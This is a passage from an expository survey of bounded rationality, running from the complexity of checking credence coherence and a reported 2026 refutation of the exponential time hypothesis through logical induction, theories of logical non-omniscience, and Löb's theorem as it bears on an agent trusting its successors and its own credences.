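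Dragonevskiy credits a 1988 paper by Georgakopoulos and colleagues with showing that this problem is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as checking ordinary beliefs for consistency, because if every credence on the list is 1, the list is coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. But a coherent list always has a short proof that it is coherent. If any distribution fits the credences in n claims, then so does one that uses at most n + 1 combinations, or 141 for 140 claims. Anyone who has the right combinations and their weights can check the sums quickly, but finding them is hard.

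Incoherence can be harder to prove than coherence. A bookmaker who has found a Dutch book still has to show that the bettor loses money in every combination of outcomes, and there may be no quick way to do so. Unless NP equals co-NP, some incoherent lists have no short proof of their incoherence.

### The 20-billion-year truth table

Cherniak's estimate of 20 billion years for about 140 propositions assumes that the computer checks every line of a truth table, which has one line for each combination of true and false propositions. To finish in that time, it would have to check about 2 × 10²⁴ lines per second, roughly two million times the rate of a machine that performs 10¹⁸ basic operations per second.

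The estimate leaves out faster methods. If the propositions fall into 14 groups of ten, and no belief connects two groups, the computer can check each group separately, and the 14 tables of 1,024 lines have only 14,336 lines. Modern programs also abandon a partial combination of truth values as soon as it makes one of the beliefs false, which can eliminate a large part of the table in one step. And if every belief has the form "p or q", where p and q are simple propositions or their negations, the computer can check the beliefs in polynomial time.

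Harder forms can also be checked without going through the whole truth table. In 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, every statement offers three alternatives, such as "the museum is open, or it is raining, or Ann is not at work". In 2011 Timon Hertli showed that a randomised method solves 3-SAT in about 1.31ⁿ steps for n propositions, leaving aside smaller factors. For 140 propositions that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ steps, which Cherniak's computer would finish in about a hundred-millionth of a second.

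Cherniak's conclusion still holds, but for a larger number of propositions. Because 1.31ⁿ still grows exponentially, it reaches the size of his truth table at about 360 propositions. A person surely has more beliefs than that, but the estimate does not show whether those beliefs are connected in ways that make the check hard.

### What changed in October 2026

Until recently, most complexity theorists thought exponential growth was unavoidable for 3-SAT. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi formulated this view in 1999 as the exponential time hypothesis. It states that, for some fixed c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with n propositions takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, adding a certain fixed number of propositions would always double this minimum.

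The hypothesis is false. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Both companies also produced Lean versions of their proofs. Other researchers soon simplified the argument, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms can also count the combinations that satisfy all the statements. An agent that considers every combination equally likely needs these counts to work out its credences.

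*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time for n propositions. Apart from smaller factors, it is 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √log n. The old hypothesis implied that the exponent could not shrink relative to n, but the fraction log log n / √log n makes it shrink as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 propositions and falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ propositions, or about 10⁷⁷.

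The discovery makes no difference to any list of beliefs that an agent could store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does only exhaustive search until the number of variables and clauses reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, which has more than 39,000 digits. On every problem that fits in the memory of any computer, the algorithm therefore tries all the combinations, as Cherniak's machine would.

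The refutation matters more for what researchers can claim to know, because many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost their support. One concerns finding k people in a network of n who all know each other. Checking every group of k people takes about nᵏ steps, and the hypothesis implied that no method could do much better. This may still be true, as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, but it now needs a different argument.

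NP-completeness rests on polynomial-time translations of other problems into the one in question, not on the hypothesis, and those translations still work. P versus NP also remains open, because the new running time is below exponential but far above polynomial.

A faster method for 3-SAT does not automatically speed up other NP-complete problems, because translating them into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables. One of Fortnow's examples is the travelling salesman problem, where the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Probabilistic satisfiability faces a similar obstacle. With n propositions and n claims, the obvious translation describes up to n + 1 combinations of n true-or-false values each. For 140 propositions and 140 claims, that is up to 19,740 values, not counting the weights, so the translated problem could take longer to solve than the original.

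### Coherent credences that ignore the evidence

An agent can easily have coherent credences even when checking credences for coherence is hard. It could imagine one complete world, in which every simple proposition is either true or false, and have credence 1 in every claim that is true there and 0 in all the others. For claims built from "and", "or" and "not", this takes little time, and the credences are perfectly coherent. A less dogmatic agent could imagine 100 worlds and use the share of them in which a claim is true as its credence. Both agents are counterexamples to the claim that any bounded agent can be coherent only to some degree, which Dragonevskiy infers from the NP-completeness of the full check.

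Such an agent can easily stay coherent if it ignores evidence, but staying coherent while respecting the evidence can be very hard. If it becomes certain that a long list of complicated statements is true, it has to find worlds in which they all hold, which is the satisfiability problem again.

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026) shows that the same difficulty affects the decisions of an agent that has to act on a message. The agent starts with coherent credences in the possible states of the world and knows exactly how a process produces messages from those states, but it has to work out how likely each message is in each state. A regulator, for example, may know how a drug trial works without having a table of the probability of every result.

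Suppose the agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella, with these payoffs:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 2 | 10 |

Liu proves that, unless one action is best in every state, no polynomial-time method can find the best choice for every process and every message. The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether most combinations satisfy a formula. A process's message can encode such a question, so that the agent should take the umbrella only if the answer is yes.

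Accepting an approximate answer helps little. An agent that always takes the umbrella gets the best possible payoff in rain and 6 out of 10 in dry weather, which guarantees at least 60% of the best expected payoff after any message. Always leaving it at home guarantees only 25%. Liu proves that, if P does not equal NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 60% after every message from every process, even with only two possible messages. An agent can therefore match the best guarantee of any such method by always taking the umbrella, whatever the message.

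These results are about the worst case, and few weather forecasts require solving a hard logic problem. Liu also finds that sampling works if there are not too many possible messages and the agent can accept occasional failures. The agent can simulate the process many times, count how often each message occurs in each state, and choose accordingly.

### Checking a few claims at a time

An agent that cannot check all its credences together can check them in small groups. Suppose three jurors each vote guilty or not guilty, and for each pair of jurors, an observer has credence 0.8 that the two voted differently. Any one or two of these credences are consistent, because for any two of the claims, both can be true, both can be false, or either one can be true alone.

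The three probabilities together are incoherent. With only two possible votes, at least two of the jurors must agree, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. If the observer buys a ticket for 0.80 on each claim, the tickets cost 2.40 and pay at most 2.00. The observer loses 0.40 if two pairs differ, and more if all the jurors agree. A bookmaker limited to two claims at a time would never find this Dutch book.

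Dragonevskiy turns this into a series of checks, originally for testing and training language models. At level k, a bookmaker may bet on at most k claims at once, and only on groups that match one of a given set of logical rules. An agent passes if no permitted bookmaker has a Dutch book against it. Level 2 includes a claim and its negation, so an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather fails. Level 3 includes the two premises and conclusion of modus ponens. The observer would also fail level 3 if the rules include the fact that three pairs cannot all differ. Each level is at least as strict as the one below, and checking all the claims together is the full test of coherence.

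For any fixed k, the check takes polynomial time, but the work grows quickly with k. A thousand claims contain 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three and about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. A faster agent can handle a larger k, but adding one to k multiplies the work many times as long as k is small compared with the number of claims.

Without the restriction to given rules, even checking single claims could be intractable, because a credence of 0.5 in a very long formula is incoherent if the formula is a contradiction, which can be hard to detect. The ladder is manageable because someone has already specified how the claims in each small group are related.

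Dragonevskiy does not claim the underlying mathematics as new. In 1990 Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams developed a similar series of approximations for optimisation problems, replacing a set that is hard to describe with larger, simpler sets that get progressively closer to it. Itamar Pitowsky studied the geometry of coherent probabilities in 1991, and Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan described sets of locally consistent probabilities in 2008. Dragonevskiy's contribution is to match the levels of approximation with bookmakers of limited ability.

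Correcting the mistakes that a low level can detect makes an agent more accurate, even if others remain. Dragonevskiy extends the accuracy argument to show that if an agent fails a level and moves to the nearest credences that pass it, its squared error falls in every possible world. The observer's nearest coherent credences are 2/3 in each claim. Moving to them reduces the squared error from 0.72 to about 0.67 if two pairs of jurors differ, and from 1.92 to about 1.33 if all three jurors agree.

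Local checks also limit the errors in a chain of reasoning, but the limit weakens as the chain gets longer. Suppose each step uses one extra premise in which the agent has credence 0.99, and the agent's credence in each conclusion is at most 0.005 below what the rule requires. Doubt then grows by at most 0.015 per step. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.95 must still have a credence of at least 0.80 after ten steps, but after 64 steps any credence is allowed. Patrick Suppes's and Ernest Adams's work on probability and inference in the 1960s and 1970s had already established how doubts add up when every step follows the rule exactly.

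Checking any fixed number of claims at a time will miss some inconsistencies, and these can be large. Suppose a raffle has 1,000 tickets and ten prizes, and an agent is certain, for each ticket, that it will win. Any ten of these credences are coherent, because any ten tickets could win. An agent that checks groups of claims would have to compare eleven at a time to find the problem, and there are more than 10²⁵ groups of eleven. But an agent that added up all the credences would get 1,000 expected winners for ten prizes and see the mistake immediately. So the number of inconsistencies an agent can find depends on which checks it chooses as well as on how many claims it can compare at once.

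## Probabilities for a reasoner still working out the consequences

An agent that cannot be fully coherent still needs some credence in every claim it has to act on. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), using the example of a person betting on a remote digit of pi. Suppose a ticket pays 1.00 if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Someone who has not worked out the digit might sensibly pay 0.10, since there are ten possible digits and no obvious reason to favour any. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so the only coherent credence is 0 or 1. To obey the theory, the person would have to compute the digit before betting, even if the computation cost more than the ticket could pay.

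Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking without paradox. Any answer has to explain why 0.10 is a reasonable price for someone who has not done the computation. A complete answer would also explain when the computation is worth doing, but most later theories explain only the price.

### Counting what the agent has not ruled out

Hacking replied in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, by changing what counts as possible. In his theory, a claim is possible for a person unless they know it is false. Someone who knows only that the digit lies between 0 and 9 has ten possibilities and can coherently give each a credence of 0.1. When a computer prints the digit, that digit gets credence 1 and the other nine are no longer possible.

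Hacking keeps the probability axioms but applies them to what the person knows. Known truths have credence 1, and if the person knows that two claims exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. He drops the assumption that people know whatever follows from their knowledge, even when it follows by a single use of modus ponens.

Eells complained that Hacking's theory excuses people who never look for their inconsistencies. It also gives little guidance to those who do look. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the axioms until someone finds a proof leaves open what the credences should be before then. In Hacking's theory, a credence of 0.91 that the digit is a 7, with 0.01 for each of the other nine digits, is as coherent as 0.1 for all ten digits.

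Two later theories develop the same approach. Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that an agent's probabilities should be coherent within a limited collection of sentences, so that someone thinking about one digit of pi does not need to have worked out the rest of arithmetic. Pettigrew's theory builds directly on Hacking's. It judges accuracy across the worlds an agent has not ruled out, and adds an account of how to change credences after learning a logical fact. Both theories permit a credence of 0.10 that the digit is a 7, but they also permit many other credences, even for an agent that has noticed no pattern in the digits.

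### Entailment as one more uncertain sentence

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber objected that tying coherence to a person's logical knowledge would leave little of the mathematics of probability. He wanted to allow an agent to be fully coherent while ignorant of some logical facts.

He started from a puzzle about Albert Einstein's argument for his theory of gravity. In 1915 Einstein showed that the theory explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that the standard rule for learning cannot explain why this should have raised anyone's confidence in the theory. Under that rule, learning evidence E changes the credence in a theory T from P(T) to P(T | E). But if E already has credence 1, the two are equal.

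Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned something else, namely that T entails E. A logically omniscient agent would have known this as soon as it thought of the theory. Garber therefore treats "T entails E" as a simple sentence, with no more internal structure than "it is raining". The possible worlds are then the combinations of true and false for T, E and "T entails E". He excludes only the combination that would break modus ponens, in which T is true, T entails E, and E is false. In an example of his, a scientist who is already certain of E has these credences:

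| | T entails E | T does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The scientist's credence in T is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Learning that T entails E rules out the second column, so the credence in T rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Garber keeps all the axioms but applies them only to the few sentences that matter to the current problem. He compares the theory to a hand-held calculator, as opposed to a scientific robot that can express every hypothesis. The agent must still be certain of any sentence that is true whether the simple sentences in it are true or false, but it can be unsure of other logical and mathematical facts. Garber thinks this is right, because not knowing the smallest prime above one million (1,000,003) is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

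Critics doubted that the new sentence means "T entails E". As van Fraassen argued in *The problem of old evidence* (1988), modus ponens is not enough to give it that meaning, because "T and E" obeys the same rule. A natural addition would require the agent to be certain that T entails E if E is certain given T under all the credences the agent might later reach. But ordinary learning never makes an agent doubt what it was certain of, so an agent already certain of E would have to be certain that every theory entails E, and could never discover that one does. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the puzzle about old evidence, and that the classical theory can solve it without additions.

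Garber's method does not determine a fair price for Savage's ticket. If "the digit is a 7" is a simple sentence, credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in it are both coherent. The agent could even have credence 0.5 in each of the ten possible digits, unless someone added a rule that at most one of them can be correct.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues ask how a reasoner's credences should develop over a long series of questions. A single bet on a digit of pi shows very little about whether 0.10 was a good price, but a reasoner who pays 0.90 for every such bet will lose money repeatedly.

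Their theory, logical induction, treats credences as prices, as the Dutch book argument does. Each sentence has a share worth 1.00 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner publishes a list of prices at which it will buy or sell shares. A separate program, the deductive process, releases theorems and never withdraws any. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to set good prices for sentences before the process reaches them.

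Traders take the place of the bookmaker. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day's buying and selling. Its running time on day n must stay below some fixed power of n, so the time allowed can grow each day, but not exponentially. The strategy can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's, but it must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in the trader's orders.

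Until the deductive process settles a sentence, the value of its shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems released so far true. As in Hacking's theory, the range of possible worlds shrinks as the reasoner learns more logic. If a trader buys one share for 0.40, the purchase counts as a gain of 0.60 in worlds where the sentence is true and a loss of 0.40 in worlds where it is false. If the process later releases the sentence as a theorem, only the worlds with the gain remain.

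A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss does not qualify, because a long enough losing streak would push the losses past any limit. A logical inductor is a program whose daily prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this criterion as a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. A trader exploits the reasoner only if it can go on winning for ever, so taking 0.20 from the reasoner once, or even a thousand times, does not count as exploitation.

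### Why the price of a theorem must tend to 1

Suppose the deductive process has released a theorem, but its price keeps falling to 0.90 or below. Consider a trader that buys one share on any day when the price is 0.90 or less, nothing when it is 0.95 or more, and a proportionate fraction in between, which keeps its orders continuous. Since the process has released the theorem, a share is worth 1.00 in every remaining world, so each full share brings a guaranteed gain of at least 0.10. If the price fell to 0.90 on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would grow without limit and without risk. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited in this way, so the price must eventually stay above 0.90. The same argument works for every number below 1, so the price tends to 1.

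This result is modest, because a reasoner could achieve it by copying the released theorems. By a similar argument, an inductor also learns about theorems whose proofs have not yet arrived. Imagine a program that always prints a number below 10 but takes longer and longer to do so. For each n, it is a theorem that the program's nth output is below 10. The nth theorem takes very little time to write down, but suppose the deductive process doesn't release it until day 2ⁿ.

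A trader that bought a share of the new theorem every day could risk an enormous loss while it waited for the proofs. It can avoid this by holding only one unproven share at a time. It buys a share on a day n when the price of the nth theorem is 0.90 or less, waits for the proof, then looks for the next such day. Its possible loss is never more than 0.95, and each completed purchase earns at least 0.10. If such days kept occurring forever, its total gains would have no limit. So the price of the nth theorem on day n must tend to 1. If the inductor has learned the pattern by about day 40, it will then be nearly certain of a theorem whose proof is due on day 2⁴⁰, about three billion years later.

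The inductor learns the pattern without being told about it, because the criterion covers every polynomial-time trader, including one that bets on this pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general result, which they call provability induction, for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm and prove that it satisfies the criterion. The algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders and takes one more into account each day. It makes versions of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each version scales down any trade that could take its total loss above its budget. The algorithm then combines the versions into one large trader, giving the version of trader number k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so that the weights add up to 1.

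Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the mixture of traders cannot profit. For example, the mixture might contain two traders, both trading in a single sentence. At price p, one buys 0.8 − p shares and the other buys 2 × (0.5 − p), where a negative number means selling. The total is 1.8 − 3p, which is zero at a price of 0.60. There the first trader buys 0.2 of a share and the second sells 0.2, so the mixture holds nothing and cannot gain. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first trader gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.08. A trader that keeps losing nears the limit of its budget and has to trade less, so it has less influence on later prices.

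With many sentences, the order for one share can depend on the prices of all the others. Suitable prices still exist, by this argument:

1. Take any list of prices. Add to each price the number of shares of that sentence that the mixture wants to buy, or subtract the number it wants to sell. If a result is above 1 or below 0, replace it with 1 or 0.
2. Because the traders respond continuously, this rule turns price lists into new price lists in a continuous way. By a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century, at least one list must stay the same under such a rule.
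3. In the unchanged list, there are three possibilities for each sentence. The mixture wants no shares, or it wants to buy at a price of 1, or it wants to sell at a price of 0. It cannot gain in any of these cases, since a share is never worth more than 1 or less than 0.

This argument would fail for a trader that bought one share at any price below 0.50 and sold one at any price of 0.50 or above. At a price below 0.50, the trader would gain if the sentence were true, and at any other price it would gain if the sentence were false. If a trader's purchases and sales vary continuously with the price, it cannot switch from buying to selling without doing neither at some price in between.

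The exact prices may not be fractions that a program can write down, so the algorithm uses prices at which the mixture can gain at most 1/2ⁿ on day n. Over all days, the mixture can therefore gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The budgets also limit the losses of the mixture's members, and with these weights their combined losses cannot exceed 2.

So no trader in the mixture can gain without limit. If the version of trader k with budget b has gained V, it contributes V/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ to the mixture's total gain, and the other members' losses reduce that total by at most 2. The total is at most 1, so V is at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. A trader that exploited the market would have limited losses, so a version with a large enough budget could make all the same trades. That version's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the bound on V.

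### What the prices learn

The price of every sentence converges to some final value. If a price rose above 0.60 and fell below 0.40 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. The trader would earn at least 0.20 per cycle and never have more than one share at risk. This works even for a sentence that nobody can prove or refute, because the trader profits from changes in price.

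The final prices are also coherent. If the final prices of a sentence and its negation added up to 1.2, then from some day on their daily prices would always add up to more than 1.1. Every day after that, a trader could repeat the bookmaker's strategy from the rain example by selling one share of each, receiving more than 1.10 and owing exactly 1.00.

Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own. In 2012, Abram Demski had already described coherent credences that a program can approach in the limit. In his construction, a random process draws sentences, with short ones more likely, and accepts each one that is consistent with those it has already accepted. The credence in a sentence is the chance that the process eventually accepts it. Neither this construction nor the similar one that Mercier and colleagues use guarantees that the program's estimates will be sensible along the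 way. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that can output only one number. A reasoner could be certain that the output is 0 and also certain that it is 1 until the program finishes, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors do better on long series of such questions, since they learn that their credences in rival answers should not add up to more than 1.

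A logical inductor can also set a reasonable price for Savage's ticket. Suppose no fast method predicts the late digits of pi better than chance, and a tenth of them are sevens. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's price on day n for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" then tends to 0.10. If the price stayed near 0.20, a trader could make money by selling shares whenever its earlier bets had been settled. If a fast method did predict the digits, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect it. The price of 0.10 is therefore reasonable relative to a given amount of computation. For any particular digit, the price eventually goes to 0 or 1 as the deductive process settles the question.

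An inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that the axioms leave open. If the price of such a sentence sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on, spending no more than 1 in total for unlimited possible gains. The price must therefore settle above 0, and since the same is true of the negation, it must also settle below 1. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but does not follow from the axioms. The inductor would become nearly certain that any given even number is the sum of two primes, but its credence in the conjecture would stay below 1. The inductor therefore breaks Gaifman's rule about general claims, as any program that approaches coherent credences about arithmetic must.

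### How long the learning takes

On any given day the prices can be badly incoherent. The algorithm prices all but finitely many sentences at 0, so there are always sentences priced at 0 along with their negations.

No program can name, for every sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within 0.1 of its final value. With such a program, anyone could run the inductor until that day and get a number within 0.1 of a coherent credence. Doing this for every sentence would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about credences that a program can only approach therefore applies to the final prices of a logical inductor.

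The cap on each trader's gains limits how often a particular mistake can occur. Suppose the tenth trader on the list sells one share each of a certain sentence and its negation whenever their prices add up to 1.20 or more. It never risks a loss, so a budget of 1 is enough, and the cap on its gains is 3 × 2¹¹ = 6,144. Each pair sold earns at least 0.20, so such prices can occur on at most 30,720 days after the trader joins the mixture. The cap does not show when those days will come, and it is far higher for a trader further down the list.

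The cap is much less useful when a trader has to wait for proofs. The trader that bets on the slow program's outputs earns as little as 0.10 per purchase, so it could complete 61,440 purchases under the same cap. If it buys its first share on day 20, the proof arrives on day 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If it buys again that day, the next proof arrives on day 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶, a number with 315,653 digits. The prices may come to match the pattern much sooner, but this calculation gives no reason to expect that.

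The algorithm is also far too slow to run. Each day it tries possible price lists until one passes the test. Even if prices were rounded to the nearest hundredth, 100 sentences would have more than 10²⁰⁰ possible lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A better search might reduce the work, but an inductor must always compute more than the traders it faces. If its prices took only polynomial time to calculate, a trader could calculate them in advance and use them to bet on sentences about those same prices.

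### From prices to decisions

Savage's question about the effort that thinking takes remains open in this theory. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, but it does not choose which ones to work on or decide when a better estimate would be worth the extra computation.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory of choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of decisions, and in each one it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. Hypotheses take the place of traders. They are fast programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject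 it only if the rewards fall short of its promises.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take 0.15 for certain or a ticket that pays 1.00 if the next digit of pi is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a payoff of 0.50. When the agent tests it, the tickets pay only about 0.10 on average, so the agent can reject it. Another hypothesis recommends the certain 0.15, and its prediction is always correct. In the long run, the agent takes the 0.15 in nearly every round, without having to calculate a digit before choosing.

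The agent doesn't have to assign probabilities to sentences it will never act on, which makes the theory closer to Savage's original problem. But the guarantees are again about the long run, and the agent learns by trying options that may turn out badly. The theory therefore suits repeated choices in which no single mistake is ruinous.

Probabilities for unproved sentences could also be useful in decisions that involve other programs. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) discusses games between programs that can read each other's source code. Some of these programs cooperate only if they can prove that the other will cooperate. If such a program runs out of time before finding a proof, it refuses to cooperate, however likely the other program was to do so. Levine suggests that logical induction could give the program a degree of confidence while it is still looking for a proof.

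### What remains for a finite agent

The criterion applies only to an endless series of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A program could price every theorem at 0 for a million years, then switch to the prices their algorithm would have given, and still satisfy the criterion. A finite agent has only a finite number of days, so the criterion, taken literally, does not rule out any credence the agent will ever have.

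A finite agent can still use the idea behind the criterion and avoid losing repeatedly to a strategy that takes little computation to check. In this weaker form, the rule about theorems requires the agent to stop underpricing any kind of theorem that a quick method can pick out, but not to be certain of every theorem. The rule that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 becomes a requirement not to repeat the same easily found violation day after day. The mathematician of 2020 who had credence 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis broke neither rule, since no quick method would have shown that 0.9 was too low. Someone who keeps buying both rain tickets at 0.60 breaks the second.

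How much this requires depends on how much computing time a trader's strategy may use. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for convenience. Limiting traders to about n² steps on day n would give inductors that learn less but run faster, and allowing traders more time would give inductors that learn more but run slower. Every strategy that fits within a smaller limit also fits within a larger one, so an inductor that withstands the traders allowed by the larger limit also withstands those allowed by the smaller. In this theory, then, greater computing power adds constraints and removes none. No program can meet the strictest version, in which the prices would have to withstand every trader that any program could run, because some trader could always calculate the prices in advance.

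## Agents that reason about their own reasoning

Traders have a reason to predict an agent's conclusions, and the agent may need to predict them too, for example before it hands a task to a later version of itself. More computing power does not remove some limits on this kind of reasoning, because they apply even to an agent that can search through every possible proof.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

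Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, such as Peano arithmetic. T ⊢ φ means "T proves φ". A proof is a finite string of symbols, which a number can encode, so arithmetic contains a sentence, □φ, that is true exactly when T proves φ. The arrow → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that T cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols, T does not prove ¬□⊥. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result:

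If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

If T proves that φ holds whenever T proves φ, then T proves φ. Levine points out that Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥. The claim that T is consistent amounts to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, L is equivalent to □L → φ. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

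1. T can verify that if it proves L, it also proves φ. A proof of L gives a proof of □L → φ, because the two are equivalent. T can also check the proof of L, which gives a proof of □L. Together these give φ. So T ⊢ (□L → □φ).
2. By assumption, T ⊢ (□φ → φ). Joining this to step 1 gives T ⊢ (□L → φ).
3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
4. T can check this proof too, so T ⊢ □L. With step 2, this gives T ⊢ φ.

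If a theory T includes the statement "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ, then by Löb's theorem T proves every φ, including 0 = 1. A consistent T can therefore prove this statement only for the φ it already proves, even though anyone who uses T presumably believes it for every φ. The theorem covers proofs of any length, however long they take to find, so a faster search makes no difference.

### A controller that needs to trust its successor

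Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 what this means for an agent that acts only on proof. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and opens a gate only if it has proved in T that doing so is safe. Engineers offer to replace it with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The old program may approve the replacement only if it can prove that whatever the new one does will be safe.

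Let S be the claim that opening the north gate at noon is safe. The old controller can read the new one's code and prove that if the new controller opens the gate at noon, it will have proved S. That gives □S, meaning that S is provable in T, but to conclude S the old controller also needs □S → S. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S → S only if T proves S. The old controller could try to prove S, and the safety of every other action the new one might take, but then it would be doing all the work the new controller was meant to take over.

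This problem is serious because an agent usually can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, so its trust has to rest on general facts about how the successor reasons. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this principle to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The successor can be the same machine at a later time, so the same argument stops the controller from trusting the proofs it will find next week.

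A successor can earn trust by using a weaker theory than T, but not by using a stronger one, because a stronger theory proves everything that T proves, and trusting it would include trusting T. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the statement "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A controller that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After a hundred replacements, the controller uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor.

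Starting from a higher number only postpones this. Each new controller can also prove less than the one before, so it may have to leave a gate closed that its predecessor could have proved safe to open. Greater capability makes the theories run out sooner if it leads a controller to improve itself more often. A hundred theories last a century at one improvement a year, but only a hundred days at one a day. Engineers would want a successor to reason at least as well as its predecessor, but this scheme requires the successor's theory to be weaker.

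### When Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem can also make cooperation possible. The program mentioned earlier that cooperates only on proof that the other will, which Levine calls FairBot, can cooperate with another FairBot. Let φ be the claim that both cooperate. If a proof of φ exists, each program will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. This can be proved in T from the programs' code, so T ⊢ (□φ → φ), and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ φ. Both programs therefore cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. The dam controller cannot use this argument, because finding a proof that a gate is safe to open does not make it safe.

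Real programs have to stop searching at some point. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for FairBots that consider only proofs of up to k symbols, and showed that two of them cooperate once k is large enough. Nobody knows how large k has to be. Levine poses a related open problem, which is how long the shortest proof of φ can be if T proves □φ → φ in k symbols. The answer also matters for the dam. If the extra length is always modest, an old controller with a short proof that it could rely on its successor's proof of S would save little effort by doing so, because it could prove S itself with only a little more work.

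### Credences that describe themselves

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. An agent that needs only a high credence that its successor is safe might therefore avoid the obstacle the theorem creates. But the agent would first need credences about its own credences, and a version of the liar paradox arises for these.

Let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 0.5", and suppose that the agent always knows its credences exactly. Its credence in G cannot be below 0.5, because it would know this, be certain that G is true, and so have credence 1. Its credence cannot be 0.5 or more either, because it would know this, be certain that G is false, and so have credence 0.

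Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided the contradiction by making the agent's self-knowledge slightly inexact. Their paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), starts from Tarski's result that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. They proved that it can still contain a symbol P for the agent's own credences, which obeys this rule for all fractions a and b:

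If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

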